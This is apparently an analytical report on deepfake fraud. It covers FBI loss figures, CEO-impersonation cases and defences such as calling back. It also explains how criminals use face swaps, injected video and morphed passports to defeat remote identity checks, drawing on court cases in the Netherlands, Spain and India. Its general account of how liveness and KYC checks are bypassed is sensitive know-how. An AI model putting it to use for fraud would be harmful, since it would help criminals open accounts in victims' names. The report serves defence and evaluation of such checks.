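| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
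| Business email compromise, including CEO fraud | 135 | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance, including relatives in distress | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

The AI column includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages, as well as deepfakes. The closest figure for deepfakes alone is the just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate a loved one's voice. The figures also depend on victims mentioning AI. The FBI thinks that many don't realise it was involved, and others may mistake a good human impostor for AI. The true share could be several times higher, but even then most of the money lost to CEO fraud in 2025 would have gone to criminals who didn't use a deepfake. Arup alone lost almost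 as much as Americans reported losing that year in all AI-related business email cases.

Hong Kong's police have kept separate deepfake statistics since 2023 and had received three cases by the end of May 2024. From January to May 2026 they recorded none among 11,565 technology crimes, which caused losses of HK$2.07 billion, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). The count is probably incomplete. The police don't record how many blackmail cases involve AI because, as the Hong Kong government explained in another reply, AI is a tool and not a category of crime. Still, the absence of recorded cases in a city that had previously seen very large ones suggests that these frauds are rare but occasionally very large, at least among those that victims report and the police recognise.

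### Calling back, second approval and detection software

Calling back would have stopped both famous frauds. In the British case, one call to the real boss stopped the second payment. In Hong Kong, a check with the head office exposed the fraud, but only after 15 transfers. Calling back works however good the fake is, because nobody has to judge it. It requires a number the victim already had and a different channel from the one the request came through. The Standard reported 2,020 hijackings of messaging accounts in Hong Kong in seven months, and anyone who replies to a hijacked account reaches the thief. Calling back doesn't help in a romance scam, because there is no real partner to call.

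The Hong Kong police also advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test them with questions. Either test would probably have exposed a recorded conference. A live face swap might pass both, and a junior employee may be reluctant to ask a finance chief to turn their head.

Requiring a second person to approve large payments should help for the same reason as calling back, provided they check the order independently. In the Hong Kong case, the fifteen transfers would have given an approver many chances to ask questions. But the criminals had told other employees to attend the meeting too, and an approver who had seen the same fake would offer little protection.

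Speed matters once the money has been sent. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a finance director whom an impostor first contacted on 24 March 2025. Four days later, police in Singapore and Hong Kong had traced and withheld more than US$499,000.

Detection software is the least certain defence. TrendAI admits its own tools are "not foolproof". According to the 2020 report, researchers found in 2018 that fake faces didn't blink normally, but deepfakes that blinked better appeared soon after they published. The report also warns that detectors work best on celebrities, because developers have more pictures of them to train on. Most fraudsters in these cases were imitating people who weren't famous.

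False alarms are a further problem. If a detector were right 99% of the time and one video call in 10,000 were fake, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every fake it caught. Such a tool makes more sense for job interviews and payment orders than for every call a company receives.

### From "trust but verify" to suspecting everything

In July 2025 TrendAI wrote that "trust but verify" might no longer be enough, and that people would have to treat all content as suspicious until it had been shown to be authentic. In January 2026 Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote, more moderately, that video evidence would need the same scepticism people already apply to suspicious emails and phone calls.

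TrendAI concedes that this has a drawback, because as trust declines, people will start to dismiss genuine content and legitimate messages. Ciancaglini and his co-authors described this danger in 2020, using an example from Gabon. In late 2018 a video appeared of the country's president, who had been out of public view for months. The video was probably genuine, but the belief that it was a deepfake fed a national crisis, and soldiers attempted a coup. The same doubt helps liars, who can dismiss a compromising recording as a fake. Participants in the scam-call experiment made both mistakes, taking AI voices for human and human voices for AI.

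TrendAI said people "must adopt tools for detecting deepfakes", which its parent company sells. The fraud cases point to a cheaper defence, which is to check any message that asks for money, data or access, however genuine it seems. The British director who rang his boss was following this old rule, and it worked. People who follow it don't have to doubt every other voice they hear.

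## Fake faces used to pass identity checks

Calling back works because the victim already has a way to reach the real person. A bank that opens accounts online doesn't have one, because the applicant is a stranger who also supplies the phone number. The bank has to rely on an identity document and a face, and it sees both through a phone or computer that the applicant controls.

### How a remote check works

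Firms differ in the details, but a full check has three stages:

1. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card. Software reads the name, number and date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. This assumes that a picture can show that the document is genuine and that the applicant is its rightful holder. A criminal who has a picture of somebody else's real document gets around this without any AI, and AI editing makes it easier to change what a picture of a document shows.
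2. The applicant takes a selfie. Software turns the selfie and the document photo into two lists of numbers describing the faces, and accepts the pair if the lists are similar enough. This assumes that the selfie shows the applicant. With a face swap it needn't, and the criminal can make the fake from the very photo that the software will compare it with. Passport photos can be ten years old, so a firm that insisted on a near-perfect match would turn away many genuine customers.
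3. A liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a real person who is present. The software may analyse depth and skin texture, or ask the applicant to turn their head. This assumes that a fake can't move on request and that the video comes straight from a camera. With a live face swap, a real person turns a real head and the false face follows.

Some firms ask only for a photo. In May 2024, TrendAI described the usual request as a photo of the applicant holding up an ID. A still photo has no movement to test, so a criminal needs only one good image.

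### Presentation and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, the criminal shows a fake, such as a photo, a mask or a screen, to a real camera. The camera also records the object that carries the fake. A screen, for example, is flat, reflects light and has a pattern of pixels, and liveness software can look for these signs.

In an injection attack, the criminal feeds fake video into the checking software in place of the camera's signal. Because there is no screen or mask in front of a lens to leave physical traces, the software has to find flaws in the fake itself or signs that the video didn't come from a camera.

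A criminal can show a deepfake to the camera on a screen or inject the same deepfake directly into the video feed. A firm that has tested its system only against masks and screens therefore knows little about how the system would handle injected video.

### Stolen, invented and shared identities

A stolen identity matches official records because it belongs to a real person, but that person may notice the theft. An invented identity has no owner to complain, and AI can generate a portrait for it that appears nowhere else on the internet. However, the criminal needs a forged document, and official records won't contain the invented person. In 2022, researchers at Trend Micro warned that deepfake models could lead to a mass appearance of people who never existed, and wrote that they had already seen signs of it.

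With face morphing, the document can be entirely genuine. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol described two methods in 2020. If a passport office accepts applicants' own photos, an applicant can submit a blend of two similar-looking people, and the state issues a real passport that matches both. Alternatively, a forger can print the blended picture over the photo on an existing document. The blending is hard to see because the photos are small, and the three organisations reported that untrained examiners and traditional detection software both had low success rates in detecting it.

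A morphed passport of the first kind could pass all three stages of a remote check because the document is real, the face is similar enough to the photo, and the person in front of the camera is alive. The best place to stop it is the passport office, which can take the photo itself.

### From one line in a list to a service with customer support

A 2020 list of eleven possible purposes for deepfakes included "fooling KYC mechanisms" as part of one item, without an actual case. Trend Micro researchers reported in 2022 that forum users had been looking for "deepfake specialists" in 2020 and early 2021 to help with accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and elsewhere. The researchers thought these criminals probably had copies of their victims' documents and lacked only a video of the face. Services for getting accounts verified had existed well before deepfakes, so the buyers were trying to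 keep an old business going as the checks became harder to pass.

By May 2024, sellers were meeting this demand. Ciancaglini and Sancho described how a customer supplied a stolen ID and the seller produced a picture of a person apparently holding it up to a camera.

Some sellers guarantee success at particular exchanges, but this may not mean that most of their attempts succeed. A seller who fails nine times out of ten can still keep the guarantee by trying again with new pictures or other stolen documents, as long as attempts are cheap.

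The July 2025 report described two more offers. In December 2024, a criminal advertised a package of manuals, software and advice for passing identity checks at exchanges, financial apps, dating apps and online casinos. According to TrendAI, the maker of made-to-order images who listed their tools in January 2025 also claimed to have passed the checks of two cryptocurrency exchanges.

Ciancaglini and Sancho were more definite in January 2026, writing that criminals were "successfully" impersonating account holders in video verification calls, often by combining stolen documents with live face manipulation. They also described techniques designed to defeat liveness checks and said some KYC bypass services came with tutorials and customer support. They didn't say how many accounts criminals had opened or taken over.

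### Is KYC bypass the largest use of deepfakes?

In July 2025 TrendAI wrote that KYC bypass "seems to be the biggest application for deepfake creation". It explained that an anonymous account at a cryptocurrency exchange is useful for laundering money. It added that the criminal can reuse a successful fake elsewhere and, unlike a CEO fraudster, who has to study a company, doesn't have to study a particular bank.

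These are good reasons to expect a lot of KYC bypass, but they don't show that it is the largest use of deepfakes. It can't be the largest use overall if pornography still dominates as it did in 2019. The authors presumably meant the largest of the uses that criminals discuss and sell in the underground.

Even there, KYC bypass may be overrepresented on the forums. Criminals can easily sell it to one another as a service, and a buyer may need it only occasionally. The Hong Kong romance gang had its own staff and premises, and had no need to advertise its face swaps. Counting offers would make KYC bypass look like a bigger business than romance scams, regardless of what each earned.

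In *AI-Generated Media Drives Real-World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* (2025), the press release for the report, Trend Micro dropped the caution and wrote that financial firms were "seeing a surge" in deepfake attempts to pass KYC checks. Neither the release nor the report gives a figure for the surge. Companies that sell identity checks do publish growth figures for such attacks, but they profit from alarm, and detected attacks can also rise because a company has more customers or a better detector.

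Official loss statistics don't settle the question either. Criminals usually open false accounts to commit some other crime. If a pensioner sends savings to such an account, the police record a phone scam or an investment fraud, and may never learn how the criminal opened it.

Criminals can also get accounts in other ways, most commonly through money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts, often for a fee. NL Times (2026) reported on a half-million-euro Dutch phone scam in which the money moved through mules' accounts.

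A mule passes the identity check with a real face and a real passport. But a mule can also keep the money or talk to the police, and a criminal has to recruit a new one whenever a bank closes an account. Trend Micro argues that criminals want an easy life, which implies that they will choose deepfakes only where these are less trouble than mules. Ciancaglini and his colleagues haven't published that comparison, so the evidence supports no more than "seems to be".

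### What reusing a fake is worth

To illustrate the argument about reuse with invented numbers, suppose a fake has a 10% chance of passing any one firm's check, and a criminal tries it at ten firms. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the criminal has about a 65% chance of getting at least one account.

The attempts may not be independent, though. Many firms buy their checks from the same few suppliers, and a fake that fails at one firm will probably fail at others with the same supplier. If all ten firms used identical software, the chance of getting at least one account would fall back to 10%. The criminal would still get one account on average, but would get all ten one time in ten and none the rest of the time.

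After a failed attempt, a firm may recognise a face or document it has rejected before, or warn other firms. But a criminal can learn from the rejection and come back with a better fake, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

### What the police cases add

In the clearest case, a man opened dozens of accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, using altered pictures of his own face. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), the bank asked applicants for a photo ID and a selfie. Some of the documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID when asked.

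The man told the court that he knew nothing about deepfakes and that somebody else had made the images by controlling his computer remotely. In June 2026 the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended. The court put the number of accounts at 47, according to *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) on Drimble, a Dutch news aggregator. Criminals had used some of the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as a bank employee and persuades the victim to move money. The man must also pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), though that sum gives little indication of what the callers' victims lost.

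This is much better evidence than a forum post because a court has established that the fakes worked repeatedly. Patishman (2026), in *The ABN AMRO Bank Case*, argues that companies worry too much about wholly synthetic faces, when fraud often uses real documents and selfies that someone has manipulated just enough to pass. Patishman works for a company that sells identity checks and has an interest in calling other controls weak, but the facts of this case fit the description.

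The case only partly supports the argument about reuse. The man seems to have found one bank where the method worked and kept using it there, with a new document for each account, instead of using one fake at several banks. One application combined a woman's ID with a selfie of a man, which led to an investigation that exposed the other accounts.

Spanish police arrested a man they accuse of trying 38 times to impersonate a total of 30 people. He wanted digital certificates, which let a person sign legally valid documents online, so the damage could extend well beyond a bank account. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he allegedly showed forged documents in live video checks while software changed his face. If so, he combined a presentation attack with what was probably an injection attack. The software failed briefly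 and revealed his real face.

The Spanish suspect also had more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities. This suggests that getting past the face check is only part of the work.

In a third case, Indian police arrested two brothers who had allegedly used AI editing apps to alter other people's identity documents. Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools to forge ID*, a short incident summary, reports that they obtained more than 70 loans worth over 10 million rupees from online lenders that required no physical verification. They seem to have relied mainly on the forged documents, without needing a moving fake face. A man in Delhi discovered the fraud when loans he had never taken out damaged his credit score.

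All three cases involve the identities of real people. Invented identities may still be common, but they are harder to notice because no real person finds the loans on their own credit record. The cases also don't give a success rate, because the Dutch figure counts accounts the man opened and the Spanish figure counts attempts.

In June 2026, a unit of India's home ministry warned that criminals may use deepfakes to get past face recognition, liveness checks and video KYC, according to Prokerala's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). It added that fraudsters may record a victim's face through deceptive video calls or fake job interviews, and persuade the victim to make particular facial movements. The criminal would then have real footage of the victim making the kind of movements a liveness check requires. The advisory only describes what criminals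 may do, so it is evidence of official concern but not of how often this happens.

### How to measure a liveness check

A liveness check can fail by accepting an attack or by rejecting a genuine customer. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing against presentation attacks, defines a separate error rate for each. A single "accuracy" figure can hide the difference, because a firm can nearly always lower one rate by letting the other rise.

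Both errors matter at a bank's scale. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine applicants, a bank with a million of them turns away 10,000, which gives it a strong commercial reason to be lenient. Ciancaglini and Sancho call this a "fundamental tension" between convenience and security.

A system can stop every attack in a small laboratory test and still be vulnerable. If it lets through 3% of such attacks on average, it has about a 5% chance of stopping all 100 in a test. At that rate, a criminal making ten independent attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

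The result also covers only the kinds of attack tested. A laboratory that tests only with masks and screens learns nothing about how the system handles injected video, and a system that stops last year's face swaps may accept newer ones. Before looking at the percentage, a buyer should ask which attacks the tester tried, how often, and how recently.

### Defences and the rules behind them

To detect injected video, a firm has to check where the signal comes from as well as what it shows. Its app can look for signs that somebody has tampered with the phone or replaced the camera, and can make unpredictable requests that a prepared recording won't satisfy. But the criminal owns the phone and can keep trying to disguise the tampering, and a live face swap can respond to many requests. Even if firms stopped injection completely, criminals could still use presentation attacks.

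Reading the passport's chip is a stronger defence against forged documents. The chip holds the holder's details and photo, along with the issuing state's digital signature. If anyone changes the photo or the name, the signature no longer matches. The applicant normally needs the passport itself, so the copies that flat-hunters sent to the Dutch fraudster would not have been enough.

A chip doesn't prove who is holding the passport. A thief with a stolen passport can still attempt a face swap, and a morphed photo that the passport office accepted will carry a valid signature. Some customers lack a suitable document or phone, and if the bank offers them a selfie check instead, criminals will use that option too.

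In 2022, Trend Micro researchers suggested relying more on irises and fingerprints, which people expose less often than their faces. This could protect customers whose irises or fingerprints the bank has already recorded. It would help much less with new customers, because the bank has nothing trustworthy to compare their scans with.

Monitoring accounts after opening can catch criminals regardless of how they got in. A bank may notice that money from many strangers arrives in a new account and leaves within minutes, whether the account was opened with a deepfake or by a mule. But the first victim's money may be gone before there is a pattern to see, and a new account has no normal behaviour for comparison. Lower transfer limits in the first weeks would reduce the loss, with some inconvenience to honest customers.

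Dutch law requires banks to know who their customers are, keep monitoring them after accepting them, and report unusual transactions to the country's financial intelligence unit, according to DNB, the Dutch central bank. Banks must check higher-risk customers more extensively. In India, the home ministry urged banks and financial technology companies to immediately strengthen their checks on new customers, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026).

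Technical standards have begun to address injection attacks. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for detecting injected biometric data, and in 2025 the US standards institute NIST added controls against injection and forged media to its digital identity guidelines. Whether a product meets a standard still depends on which attacks the tester tries, and a bank that buys a certified face check can lose the benefit if it accepts a woman's passport with a man's selfie.
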